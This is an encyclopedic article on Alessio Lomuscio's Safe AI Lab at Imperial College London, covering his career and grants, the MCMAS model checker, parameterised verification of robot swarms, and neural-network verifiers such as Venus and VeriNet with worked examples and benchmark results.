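# Alessio Lomuscio's Safe AI Lab at Imperial College London: history and people

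## Who is Alessio Lomuscio, and what posts and funding built his group?

Alessio Lomuscio is a computer scientist who leads the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL), a research group in the Department of Computing at Imperial College London. He trained as an engineer in Milan and then worked on logic in Birmingham. His group, formerly called Verification of Autonomous Systems (VAS), develops mathematical methods and software for showing that AI systems behave as their designers require. These systems include autonomous vehicles, robots, conversational assistants and software agents that run business workflows. SAIL says it now works on finding their weak points, establishing formal guarantees about their behaviour, training them to be robust and monitoring them in use.

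Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the proof covers, whereas testing checks only some cases. For example, a small program that controls two sets of traffic lights at a crossroads might be required never to show green on both at once. An engineer could test it for a month and still miss a fault that appears only if a pedestrian presses the button in the half-second while one light is changing. To verify the program, an engineer would list the nine possible combinations of two three-colour lights and work out from the program which can follow which, including after button presses. If the program can only ever reach four of the nine from switch-on, and green-green is not one of them, the requirement holds whatever pedestrians do and however long the lights run.

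The proof covers the program as the engineer modelled it and the requirement as she wrote it down, which verifiers call the specification. It doesn't cover a lamp that sticks on green because of bad wiring. In *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with*, an Imperial feature on explainable AI, Silverman quotes Lomuscio as saying that the work on neural networks is "not a matter of experimenting on them, but arriving at mathematical proofs". Lomuscio also speaks of complete confidence that safety-critical systems will perform correctly in all scenarios. That claim is too strong, unless "all scenarios" means all those that the model and the specification cover.

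### From Milan to Imperial

Lomuscio took a *laurea*, the long Italian first degree, in electronic engineering at the Politecnico di Milano in 1995. That date comes from *Alessio Lomuscio*, a profile on the careers site AcademicJobs, which is weaker evidence than a university record. His own homepage, a stronger source, dates his PhD to 1999 and gives its field as formal epistemic logic, the logic of statements about what an agent knows. *Team*, his list of past and present colleagues, names Marco Colombetti as his master's supervisor and Mark Ryan as his PhD supervisor.

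Lomuscio's thesis at the University of Birmingham is titled *Knowledge Sharing among Ideal Agents*. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry, *Alessio R. Lomuscio*, has "Information Sharing" instead of "Knowledge Sharing", but it lists the same university, year and supervisor, so this is presumably a mistake rather than a second thesis.

Nicholas Jennings, Michael Wooldridge and Marek Sergot supervised Lomuscio's postdoctoral research. Jennings and Wooldridge were prominent in the study of multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots each act on their own information. Sergot worked on logic in computing. Lomuscio then became a lecturer at King's College London and a senior lecturer at University College London, and joined Imperial in 2006. AcademicJobs is again the source for these posts, and gives no years for King's or University College. It also lists Lomuscio as a Distinguished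 Member of the Association for Computing Machinery and a Fellow of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence.

### The 2010 fellowship and the swarm project

In July 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the UK's main public funder of those subjects, gave Lomuscio a Leadership Fellowship. Smith and Goodchild (2010), in *Next generation of science leaders at Imperial awarded £8 million*, write that these fellowships support talented researchers with the most potential to become international leaders. Imperial's Rector, Sir Keith O'Nions, added that the money would let them strengthen their research groups. Lomuscio's project, "Trusted autonomous systems", was worth £1,066,423, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant winners* (2010).

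The stated purpose would still fit an announcement from the lab today. Smith and Goodchild reported that Lomuscio would develop programs and models to check automated systems, such as driverless cars and medical robots, before anyone used them in the community. The checks were to cover safety as well as legal, ethical, social and regulatory standards. That is a very broad promise. Somebody has to turn an ethical or legal standard into a precise specification before a verifier can check a system against it, and much of the difficulty lies in writing that specification.

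In practice, the fellowship funded narrower work. SAIL's *Verification of Swarm Systems* describes a project that ran from 2012 to 2020 on robot swarms, which are large numbers of robots that coordinate on a common task, such as surveillance or the maintenance of an industrial plant. A conventional check of a swarm of ten robots doesn't show how a swarm of eleven will behave, and checking every possible size separately would never end. The project looked for methods that verify swarms of any size at once, an approach called parameterised verification. It extended these methods to swarms in which some robots develop faults, and to swarms that robots join or leave while the system is running. SAIL lists seventeen publications from the project, all by Lomuscio with Panagiotis Kouvaros, Edoardo Pirovano or both.

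SAIL lists the Royal Academy of Engineering and EPSRC as funders of the swarm work. The Academy almost certainly did not back it from the start, because its contribution was Lomuscio's Chair in Emerging Technologies, which dates from 2018. The funding on record before then is the EPSRC fellowship. An EPSRC studentship also supported the project in its later years.

### Two awards in the spring of 2018

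Two awards in 2018 turned the group's funding towards machine learning. On 1 March SAIL (2018) announced a grant under Assured Autonomy, a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. On 10 April it announced the Academy chair. Lomuscio and Lalit Maganti had already written a paper on verifying neural networks in 2017, and the awards supported the group's interest in the subject for several years.

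DARPA (2020) described the problem behind Assured Autonomy in terms of "learning-enabled cyber-physical systems", which are machines whose physical behaviour depends partly on software that has learned from data, such as a drone that steers by a trained neural network. DARPA worried that without assurances of safety and correct operation, nobody could trust such machines enough to deploy them widely in defence. It wanted assurance both when engineers design a system and continually while it operates.

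Imperial's share of the programme ran until 2022. SAIL's *Assured Autonomy* gives two objectives: to analyse neural networks in isolation, and to analyse how several learning components interact with one another and with their environment. The second matters because proving that a network classifies an image correctly does not prove that an aircraft acting on the classification will stay on the runway. SAIL lists twelve publications from the project, including one on neural-network systems in the aircraft domain, and Venus, a tool for verifying networks. Judging by that list, the group worked mostly on the design-time half of what DARPA wanted. Nearly all the papers concern proofs about a network or a model of a system, and no title mentions monitoring a system in operation.

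The Chair in Emerging Technologies is a research award from the Royal Academy of Engineering, the UK's national engineering academy. A panel of Academy Fellows led by Sir Nigel Shadbolt chose ten winners in the 2018 round, according to the Academy's *Academy funds global research visionaries to advance emerging technologies*. Lomuscio's award was worth £1.3 million over ten years, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial academic receives Chair in Emerging Technologies*. That averages £130,000 a year, a small budget for a laboratory. The award mainly pays for the holder's time, and Lomuscio welcomed it as a chance to spend "considerable amounts of time" on the technical problems.

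Lomuscio also announced that he would begin with guarantees for simple systems built on feed-forward networks, in which data pass through the layers once and in one direction, and on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across a whole image. He would then move to large networks and to recurrent ones, which feed part of their output back in and so have a kind of memory. The group did not follow this order strictly, since SAIL's list for the DARPA project includes a paper on recurrent networks at a conference in early 2019, less than a year after the announcement.

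Jennings, by then Imperial's Vice-Provost for Research and Enterprise, predicted in the same announcement that the programme would form the basis for government certification of AI. This is best read as a hope, because he was praising his former postdoctoral researcher on the day of an award.

The older research on swarms helped to win the chair, although the chair's announced plan was all about neural networks. Imperial submitted Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (2016) to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, and noted that the paper had contributed to the £1.3 million award. The chair's money also helped to pay for about the last two years of research on swarms.

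The Royal Academy of Engineering probably renewed Lomuscio's chair, which would then run until 2028. SAIL's *Alessio Lomuscio awarded RAEng fellowship* gives the terms as five years, renewable for five more, so the ten-year figure always assumed a renewal. The Academy's current guidance, *How to apply*, describes a full review in the fifth year that looks at progress against the original milestones, commercial potential and routes to impact. Lomuscio's review would have been due around 2023. The Academy's page on his award, *Chair in Emerging Technologies 2018*, does not mention the result, but his homepage still lists the chair. That homepage has been revised since the first five years ended, as its timeline of research themes includes an entry that begins in 2025.

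### The chair and the professorship

Lomuscio's post is at Imperial College London, where he is Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence, according to the university's page *Professor Alessio Lomuscio*. Imperial confers that title, and the Royal Academy of Engineering, which awards his separate Academy chair, has no part in it. Under the Academy's *Eligibility criteria* for a later round, a winner who is not yet a professor should become one on taking up the chair, but Lomuscio already was one.

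The date of Lomuscio's present Imperial title is harder to establish, because neither Imperial's profile nor his homepage gives a start date for it or mentions an earlier title. Smith and Goodchild called him "Dr" in July 2010. AcademicJobs lists an inaugural lecture in 2013, on trusting autonomous machines. British universities usually hold such lectures for new professors, so he was most likely promoted between those dates. Imperial's 2018 announcement of the Academy chair uses only "Professor Lomuscio". This is only weak evidence that "Safe Artificial Intelligence" came later, because press offices often shorten titles.

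### Grants shared with other institutions

The group was one of several partners in two later projects. Secure AI Assistants, funded by EPSRC, ran from June 2020 to November 2024. It studied assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri, which about seven million people in the UK were using every day when the project began. Jose Such at King's College London led it, with Imperial's Department of Computing as the academic partner and Microsoft among the companies involved. The researchers aimed to understand attacks on the whole system of models, users and companies around an assistant, then develop ways to specify, verify and monitor its security and explain it so that ordinary users could understand.

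Imperial's natural part in this project, SAIS, was verification, and the project advertised for a researcher to join Lomuscio's group and work on the security of assistants based on machine learning. The project's total funding is uncertain, because King's College London's *EPSRC awards £1.5m funding to King's-led Secure AI Assistants research* (2020) gives £1.5 million, while the university's *Secure AI Assistants (SAIS)* gives £1,155,316. Both figures cover the whole project, so Imperial's share was smaller.

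EVENFLOW, a European Union project, ran from October 2022 to September 2025, according to AIODP's *EVENFLOW*. It studied how to forecast critical events from streams of changing data early enough to act on them. The partners combined neural networks, which pick out features from raw data, with symbolic reasoning, which assembles those features into patterns that people can read. Their three trial cases were the course of a patient's cancer, the movements of transport robots in a factory, and faults in underground water pipes. Athena Research Center's *Robust Learning and Reasoning for Complex Event Forecasting* lists Imperial as a partner, along with others including the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and DFKI, the German research centre for AI.

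According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the plan included verification to help address the brittleness of neural predictors, meaning their tendency to fail when the input changes slightly. SAIL's *Robust Learning and Reasoning for Complex Event Forecasting (“EVENFLOW”)* describes the group's job as building verification methods for these mixed systems, along with a function that produces counter-examples. A counter-example is a concrete input on which the forecaster breaks its specification, and it is often the more useful result for an engineer because it shows what to repair.

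SAIL's *Projects* now lists the swarm, DARPA, Secure AI Assistants and EVENFLOW grants as completed. Of the awards described here, only the Academy chair would still be funding Lomuscio's research, if it runs its full term.

### The doctoral centre

Lomuscio also helped to found the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, which became a source of students. UKRI stands for UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body. King's College London leads the centre in collaboration with Imperial. The centre's *Training the next generation of experts* describes its programme as using symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. This approach was familiar to Lomuscio's group, which had its origins in logic. The centre had students by 2019.

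Michael Luck was the founding Director and Lomuscio the founding Deputy Director, alongside four founding Co-Directors. Silverman describes Lomuscio as the Imperial lead, so he represented the junior of the two partner institutions.

Lomuscio no longer seems to be deputy director of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI. The centre's *People* lists him among previous members of the leadership team, without a departure date. King's College London's *Professor Alessio Lomuscio* still lists him as deputy director. However, its biography also describes robot swarms as active work, and the swarm project ended in 2020, so the centre's list is the more reliable source. SAIL still recruits PhD students through the centre.

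## What did the group study before neural networks?

Before 2017, Lomuscio's group worked mainly on systems of several interacting agents, and many of the requirements it tried to prove were about what those agents know. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, Lomuscio divides the period into work on formal logic in the 1990s, work on automated checking in the 2000s, and a push towards larger systems, such as robot swarms, from 2010 to 2017.

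Some software requirements concern what the parties involved know. Secrecy, for example, means that an outsider never learns a certain fact, and an authentication protocol is useless unless each side knows who is at the other end. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, argue that epistemic logic is a natural language for such requirements. These requirements are hard to express in ordinary temporal logic, which describes only what happens and in what order.

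### What it means for a program to know something

The group's work is based on the interpreted system, a model of interacting agents that Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi popularised in the 1990s. Each agent has a local state, which is all the information available to it at that moment, such as the values of its variables. It also has a set of possible actions, a protocol that determines which of them it may take in each local state, and a rule that determines its next local state from all the agents' actions. The agents' surroundings, such as a communication channel, are treated as one more agent, called the environment. A global state combines all the local states to describe the whole system at one moment.

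Agent *i* knows P in a global state exactly when P holds in every reachable global state where *i* has the same local state. A reachable state is one that the system can get into from its starting point. This definition makes no claim about minds. Under it, an agent "knows" everything that follows from its local state, however hard that would be to work out.

The bit-transmission problem shows the definition at work. A sender wants to deliver one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages in either direction but never alters them. The sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver does nothing until it gets the bit, and then keeps sending acknowledgements. If the bit is 0, the agents can be in three combinations of local states. (The table leaves out the channel's own state, which neither agent sees.)

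| Stage | Sender's local state | Receiver's local state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has arrived | bit 0, no acknowledgement | empty |
| The bit has arrived | bit 0, no acknowledgement | 0 |
| The acknowledgement has arrived | bit 0, acknowledgement | 0 |

Bit 1 has three matching combinations, making six in all. At the start, the receiver's local state is empty whether the bit is 0 or 1, so the receiver doesn't know the bit. If the bit is 0, the receiver's local state becomes 0 when the bit arrives. The sender's bit is 0 in both reachable combinations with that local state, so from then on the receiver knows the bit.

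After the bit gets through, the sender does not yet know that the receiver knows it, because the sender's local state is the same as before. That state changes only when the acknowledgement arrives, not when the receiver sends it. Only one combination of local states is then possible, and in it the receiver has the bit, so the sender knows that the receiver knows it.

However long the two agents exchange messages, they never reach common knowledge, in which everyone knows P, everyone knows that everyone knows P, and so on without end. Even after the sender gets the acknowledgement, the receiver can't tell whether it arrived. If it hadn't, the sender couldn't rule out that the receiver lacks the bit, and a receiver without the bit couldn't rule out that it is 1. Lomuscio and colleagues use the protocol as their worked example and confirm that the sender's knowledge holds and common knowledge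 fails.

In *MCMAS*, an earlier paper on the same software, Lomuscio and Raimondi checked versions with a faulty receiver. If the receiver sometimes fails to send an acknowledgement, the requirement still holds, because any acknowledgement that arrives still means the receiver has the bit. The requirement fails if the receiver can acknowledge a bit it never got, because the sender can then get an acknowledgement when the receiver doesn't have the bit.

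### Model checking and MCMAS

Six combinations are easy to check by hand. Model checking automates this process. A program computes the reachable states of a model, finds those in which the specification holds, and reports whether they include the starting states. To find where agent *i* knows P, the program takes the states where P is false, adds every state that *i* cannot tell apart from one of those, and removes them all from the set of reachable states. Agent *i* knows P in the states that remain.

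The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of agents. If each of *n* agents has *k* local states, there are up to *kⁿ* combinations, before counting the environment. Ten agents with ten local states each have up to ten billion combinations, and an eleventh agent raises that to a hundred billion.

MCMAS, the group's model checker, works with sets of states instead of listing states one at a time. Lomuscio and Raimondi first released it in 2003, and the VAS group was still maintaining it after 2020. MCMAS numbers the states in binary and describes a set of them by a formula over the binary digits that is true for exactly the states in the set. It stores the formula as a binary decision diagram, a branching chart that tests one digit at a time, and shrinks the chart by merging repeated parts and dropping tests that make no difference. In a small example from Lomuscio and colleagues,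 this reduces the chart from fifteen nodes to five. MCMAS carries out every step of the checking on these diagrams, so the running time depends more on their size than on the number of states.

This works only if the sets have enough regularity to compress, and the order in which the diagram tests the digits can greatly affect the running time. One of the test problems in the 2015 paper was a puzzle about a general who races his horses against a king's. MCMAS solved the 40-horse version in under four minutes with one ordering but ran past a 24-hour limit with another. The faster ordering took about 41 minutes on the 35-horse version. Lomuscio and colleagues thought the smaller version took longer because its model was less regular.

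In 2011 Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues gave MCMAS a stronger test than puzzles. In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle*, they applied it to Autosub6000, a robot submarine that surveys the deep sea floor, sometimes under polar ice and out of contact with its ship. They translated an engineering model of the vehicle into 27 agents, including mission control, the echosounder, the battery monitor and a human observer on the ship. A compiler injected thirteen faults that could arise on a real mission. The model with these faults had about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ reachable states, out of 6.2 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. MCMAS checked 85 specifications on it in just under two hours.

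Epistemic logic let Ezekiel and colleagues specify what a part of the system should know. For example, when mission control enters its first emergency ending, it should know that either the battery is low or obstacle avoidance has failed, even though it doesn't know which. MCMAS reported that this specification and the paper's other four were true. The proofs cover a simplified version of the engineers' model, in which everything moves in discrete steps. The team found bugs along the way, but these were mistakes in their own model rather than faults in the submarine.

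### Proofs for any number of agents

Decision diagrams delay the explosion in the number of states but don't prevent it, and they don't help when the number of agents is unknown. Parameterised verification covers every possible number of agents at once. To use it, a designer writes one template that all the agents follow and another for the environment.

The group's main tool here was the cutoff. A number *c* is a cutoff if the specification holds with *c* agents exactly when it holds with every number of agents from *c* upwards. Once a cutoff *c* is known, ordinary model checking of systems with up to *c* agents is enough to determine whether the specification holds for systems of every size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) proved a first cutoff result for a restricted class of multi-agent systems.

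Later that year, Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems* extended the approach to agents that interact with the environment one at a time. In their example, trains run on circular tracks that all pass through one narrow tunnel. A controller turns a light red when a train enters and green when it leaves. The specification is that whenever a train is in the tunnel, it knows that no other train is there.

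They proved that a cutoff exists if the environment already allows any shared action, such as entering the tunnel, that a single agent can get to next by its own private moves, and if this stays true after the two have taken the action together. The cutoff is then two or the number of different agents that the specification mentions, whichever is larger. For the trains it is two. MCMAS-P, an extension of MCMAS, tested the condition and checked the two-train system, which has eight reachable states, in under a tenth of a second. That proved the specification for any number of trains. MCMAS by itself took 22 minutes on sixty trains and couldn't finish eighty within an hour.

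Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved that some systems have no cutoff. They used a system in which an agent can go round a loop only after another agent has moved into a dead end, so each lap uses up an agent. Because a specification can refer to the number of laps, there is a specification for any proposed cutoff *c* that is true with *c* agents and false with *c* + 1.

Apt and Kozen showed in 1986 that the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle the question for every system and specification. How much a verifier can achieve depends on how the agents interact. Kouvaros analysed several cases in his 2015 doctoral thesis, *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems*, which shares its title with his 2016 article with Lomuscio. If agents only act privately or all together, a cutoff always exists and the problem is decidable. If an agent can also interact with the environment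 individually, as the trains do, the thesis offers a fast procedure that works when the environment can keep up and gives no answer when it can't.

### A swarm that loses a robot

The best case study of cutoffs is on robot swarms, the subject of the group's long project under the EPSRC fellowship. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) examined the alpha algorithm, which is supposed to keep a swarm together using only short-range wireless. A robot counts as connected if enough others are in range, and it moves forward while connected. If it disconnects, it turns round and heads back. Once it reconnects, it makes a random quarter-turn and carries on.

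Dixon and colleagues found in 2012 that a swarm of three robots can fail to stay connected. Larger swarms might have done better, since the appeal of a swarm is that good behaviour emerges from having many robots. Kouvaros and Lomuscio placed the robots on a five-by-five grid whose edges wrap round, with a range of one square. The specification was that every robot knows it will be connected infinitely often, so none is permanently cut off.

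Their earlier methods could not handle these robots, so they built an abstract model that follows one robot exactly and records only which local states the others occupy, not how many robots are in each. If the specification holds in the abstract model, it holds for swarms of every size. It failed there, but it could still have held for actual swarms, because the abstract model may allow behaviour that no actual swarm can produce. MCMAS-P then searched for a size at which a swarm can reproduce the abstract behaviour. Such a search may never end, but this one found a cutoff of three after about nine minutes. The three-robot system has 177,243 states, and checking it took another 15 seconds. The specification failed for that system, so it fails for every swarm of three or more robots.

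The failure is easy to picture. Three robots start on the same square, and two happen to set off east and one west. The pair stay connected and keep going. The third turns round and follows them at the same speed, so it never catches up. (Kouvaros and Lomuscio set the threshold for being connected at two, which presumably includes the robot itself, because the pair counts as connected.)

Simulation could not have established this for all sizes. But the result covers only one small grid, one range and one threshold, and the modelled robots do nothing to avoid collisions, so it does not show that the alpha algorithm fails in general. A specification about all possible runs also fails if a single run breaks it, even if such runs are rare.

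### Odds, faults and strategies

Probabilistic verifiers can account for how rare a failure is. SAIL's *Software* lists four such verifiers for swarms of any size, which the group presented at conferences between 2018 and 2020. All four build on PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour. One checks properties that should emerge within a time limit, and another handles robots that may develop faults.

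The group had first studied faulty swarms without probabilities. In *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), Kouvaros and Lomuscio asked what proportion of faulty agents a system of any size can tolerate. They added faults, such as a variable that sticks or flips, to the agent template and let up to a chosen fraction of the agents follow the faulty version. A designer can then require a property to hold throughout, or only to hold again at some point after a fault. For the class of systems they considered, the method always gives an answer.

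Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues also studied open systems, which agents join and leave during a run. Verification is undecidable in general for these systems too, but they found a decision procedure for one class and a partial procedure for another. They released both procedures in a tool named MCMAS-OP.

Other extensions concern what agents can bring about rather than what they know. Lomuscio and Raimondi illustrate the difference with a card game in which the ace beats the king, the king beats the queen and the queen beats the ace. The player and an opponent each get one of the three cards, and the player may keep its card or change it. One choice always wins, so in a weak sense the player can always win. But the player can't see the opponent's card, and MCMAS correctly reports that the player has no winning strategy it could follow without guessing. Later versions, such as MCMAS-SLK,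 accept specifications in strategy logic, which can refer to particular strategies as well as to what a group can achieve.

### The need for an explicit model

All these methods need a person, or a compiler working from a person's design, to write out how each agent behaves. For the sender in the bit-transmission problem, this takes about twenty lines in MCMAS's input language, which define two variables, three actions, a protocol, and a rule for when the acknowledgement counts as received. The submarine took much more work, but its engineering model already had explicit states and transitions to translate.

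A trained neural network doesn't provide a usable table of states and actions, although its weights fully determine what it does and anyone with the file can read them. Even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms. No protocol could list an action for each, and a decision diagram isn't guaranteed to compress the network's responses to a manageable size. A designer can't write the rules by hand either, because people usually train a network when they don't know what the rules should be. Cutoffs don't help, because they deal with many copies of an agent whose behaviour is already explicit. To verify agents with neural components, the group had to reason about the arithmetic inside the network.

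## How did the group come to verify neural networks?

The group began by verifying a single network on its own. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) asked whether a trained network can ever produce a given output when its input comes from a given range. They called this the reachability problem. If the output would be a mistake, such as a controller pushing the wrong way, proving that the network can't produce it proves the network safe in that one respect.

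Their method applies to ReLU networks. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). A unit is either on, with output z, or off, with output 0. The arithmetic is simple in either state, but the problem is difficult because *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

### A network written as inequalities

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show the main methods. The input x lies between 0 and 1, and the output is y:

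- h₁ = max(0, x − 0.5)
- h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − x)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The specification is that y ≤ 0.6 for every permitted x. A person can see that y is the distance from x to 0.5, so y never exceeds 0.5. A network with thousands of units is too large to check this way, so a program needs a procedure for checking it.

The crudest method bounds each unit separately. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, h₁ is at most 0.5. The same is true of h₂, so y is at most 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because it combines the value of h₁ at x = 1 with the value of h₂ at x = 0.

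Lomuscio and Maganti instead turned the whole network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit gets one extra variable, δ, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, give the encoding for a unit whose z lies between a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u*:

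- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ uδ
- h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the second and fourth lines force h to equal z. If δ is 0, the first and third force h to be 0. The verifier then adds the opposite of the specification, y > 0.6, and uses a solver to look for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution contains a counter-example, and if there is no solution, the specification holds.

For two units, the solver could try all four combinations. With only h₁ on, y is x − 0.5, and with only h₂ on, y is 0.5 − x; both are at most 0.5. If both units are on or both are off, x has to be 0.5 and y is 0. So y never exceeds 0.6. For larger networks, solvers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and discards those that computed bounds already settle.

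In exact arithmetic this method is sound, meaning it never approves an unsafe system, and complete, meaning it settles every case given enough time. That can take a very long time, and in 2017 the method could handle only small networks. Lomuscio and Maganti tested it on networks of several sizes, and it found a fault in a controller in under a second. Their text and results table give different times for the handwritten-digit network, so that experiment is not a reliable measure of the method's speed.

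### Networks inside agents

The group soon put the network back into an agent. In 2018 it presented NSVerify, a tool that checks which states an agent and its environment can reach together. A ReLU network replaces the agent's hand-written protocol, and a person describes only the environment.

RNSVerify followed in 2019. It verifies recurrent networks, which have a memory, by copying the network for each time step and joining the copies into one long feed-forward network. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) point out in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* that this combined network grows rapidly with the number of steps.

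VenMAS, from 2020, comes in two versions. According to SAIL, one allows an environment that can respond to the same action in several ways, and the other allows several agents that each perceive the world through a neural network. This brought the group back to multi-agent systems, but the specifications for these neural agents covered only a limited number of steps, whereas MCMAS could check specifications about runs of any length.

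### Venus and dependencies between units

All these tools relied on MILP, so they could only handle problems that MILP could solve. Botoeva and colleagues built Venus, partly with the DARPA and Academy funding, to reduce the number of combinations the solver has to search.

In the example, h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive, because x can't be above and below 0.5 at once. Botoeva and colleagues call this kind of relationship, where the state of one unit fixes the state of another, a dependency. With this dependency, even the crude bounds are enough to show that y ≤ 0.5, because whichever unit is positive is at most 0.5 and the other is 0. In a network with *n* undecided units, any one dependency rules out a quarter of the 2ⁿ combinations of states. Venus searches for dependencies while the solver is running, because more of them appear once the solver has fixed some units. It can also split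 the input range and check each piece separately.

The team tested Venus on three standard benchmarks. Two concern local robustness, meaning that no change to an input within a stated range alters the network's decision. One uses 100 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and the other uses 100 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, with one network for each. The third benchmark, ACAS Xu, has 172 verification problems and 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to steer to avoid collisions. The team compared Venus with Marabou and Neurify, then the leading complete verifiers, and with the group's own NSVerify. Each problem had a one-hour time limit.

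| Tool | MNIST: solved of 100 | CIFAR-10: solved of 100 | ACAS Xu: solved of 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 100 (1.7 hours) | 100 (14 minutes) | 170 (5.5 hours) |
| NSVerify | 95 (7.5 hours) | 100 (1.9 hours) | 6 (stopped at 24 hours) |
| Neurify | 65 (35 hours) | 76 (24 hours) | 167 (6.6 hours) |
| Marabou | 0 (stopped at 24 hours) | 0 (stopped at 24 hours) | 156 (39 hours) |

Venus solved the most problems, or tied for the most, on every benchmark. Its advantage was in finishing hard problems, since Neurify was faster on easy ones. On the digit images that Venus, NSVerify and Neurify all solved, Neurify averaged 0.11 seconds and Venus 9.1. The total times are less informative because Neurify ran out of memory on 35 of the digit images. Botoeva and colleagues counted each of these as a full hour, which accounts for nearly all of Neurify's 35 hours.

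Dependency analysis doesn't explain the ACAS Xu results either, because the team switched it off for those networks. They have few inputs, so splitting the input range works well. Splitting hardly helps with images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs. Dependency analysis did help there, reducing the average time from 38 seconds to 26 on the digit images that every version of Venus solved. Venus still needed a different set of extra constraints, which Anderson and colleagues had devised, to solve the last two images.

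Kouvaros and Lomuscio extended the idea in 2021 with *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*. They used dependencies to choose where to split a problem, so that the sub-problems have fewer undecided units.

### VeriNet and symbolic bounds

Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020) used a different method in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*. Their tool, VeriNet, uses symbolic interval propagation, which carries formulas in the input x through the network instead of numbers.

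The graph of a ReLU unit bends at zero, so VeriNet encloses an undecided unit between two parallel straight lines. The upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which gives h₁ ≤ x/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When VeriNet adds the two, x cancels and y ≤ 0.5. The formulas preserve the fact that both units depend on the same x, which the crude bounds had lost. A MILP solver finds the same upper lines if it lets δ take fractional values, but it needs variables for every undecided unit in the network. VeriNet computes the lines layer by layer and gives its solver only formulas in terms of the inputs.

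VeriNet also searches for counter-examples. Suppose the specification were y ≤ 0.4, which is false. The bounds allow y to be 0.5 at any x, so the solver might return x = 0.6 as a candidate. VeriNet runs the network there and gets y = 0.1, which satisfies the specification. It then moves x in small steps in whichever direction increases y, and once x passes 0.9 it has a real counter-example. If this search fails, VeriNet splits one unit into its on and off cases and starts again on each. It picks the unit whose loose bounds contribute most to the looseness of the output bounds.

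Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with Neurify on 1,350 problems about handwritten digits, using networks of 48, 100 and 1,024 units. VeriNet found all 453 unsafe cases in under a second each, while Neurify ran for an hour on several without an answer. Almost all of that gain came from the search for counter-examples, since only one unsafe case needed a split. On safe cases that needed splitting, VeriNet was usually about ten times faster.

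They also verified some properties of a CIFAR-10 network with 56,384 ReLU units, to their knowledge the largest that any complete method had handled. With a limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel value, VeriNet proved 49 of 50 images safe and found a counter-example for the other. With a limit of 0.5, it proved none safe, found 13 counter-examples and left 37 undecided. These limits appear to be on the usual scale from 0 to 255, in which case the successful proofs cover only changes smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

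A year later, Henriksen and Lomuscio's *DEEPSPLIT* improved how the verifier chooses which unit to split. Splitting a unit tightens the bounds on later units, which in turn tightens the bounds on units after those. The new method also estimates this indirect effect. On one digit-recognition network, verification took 32 seconds with that estimate and 430 without it.

They compared DeepSplit with the earlier VeriNet, Venus and Marabou, and with two other groups' tools, nnenum and ERAN, on problems from the 2020 verification competition. On simple digit networks, DeepSplit was 157 times faster than nnenum by their measure, but proved only 109 cases safe to nnenum's 107. On convolutional networks, DeepSplit proved 240 cases safe and found 42 unsafe, while ERAN proved 251 safe and found three unsafe. They left out tools that depend heavily on graphics processors (GPUs).

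### The verification competition

DeepSplit became part of VeriNet, which entered the second international Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2021. The competition runs many groups' verifiers on a shared set of problems. The VAS group reports that VeriNet came second overall and first among tools that did not use GPUs. Venus competed too, on three of the benchmarks, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). VeriNet entered every benchmark in 2022, but *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) notes that the competing version was not public.

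A more recent reference point for complete verification at scale is α,β-CROWN, a verifier from outside the group. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, singles it out as the exemplar. Like VeriNet, α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof of local robustness covers one input, one range of changes and one property, so proofs about a hundred images guarantee nothing about another image. A robust decision can also be wrong, since a network can label a picture of a dog as a cat and give the same label to every altered version in the range. Bollig (2026) explains in *Verification of Neural Networks* that verifiers don't simply prove correctness because somebody would have to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could do that would probably not need the network.

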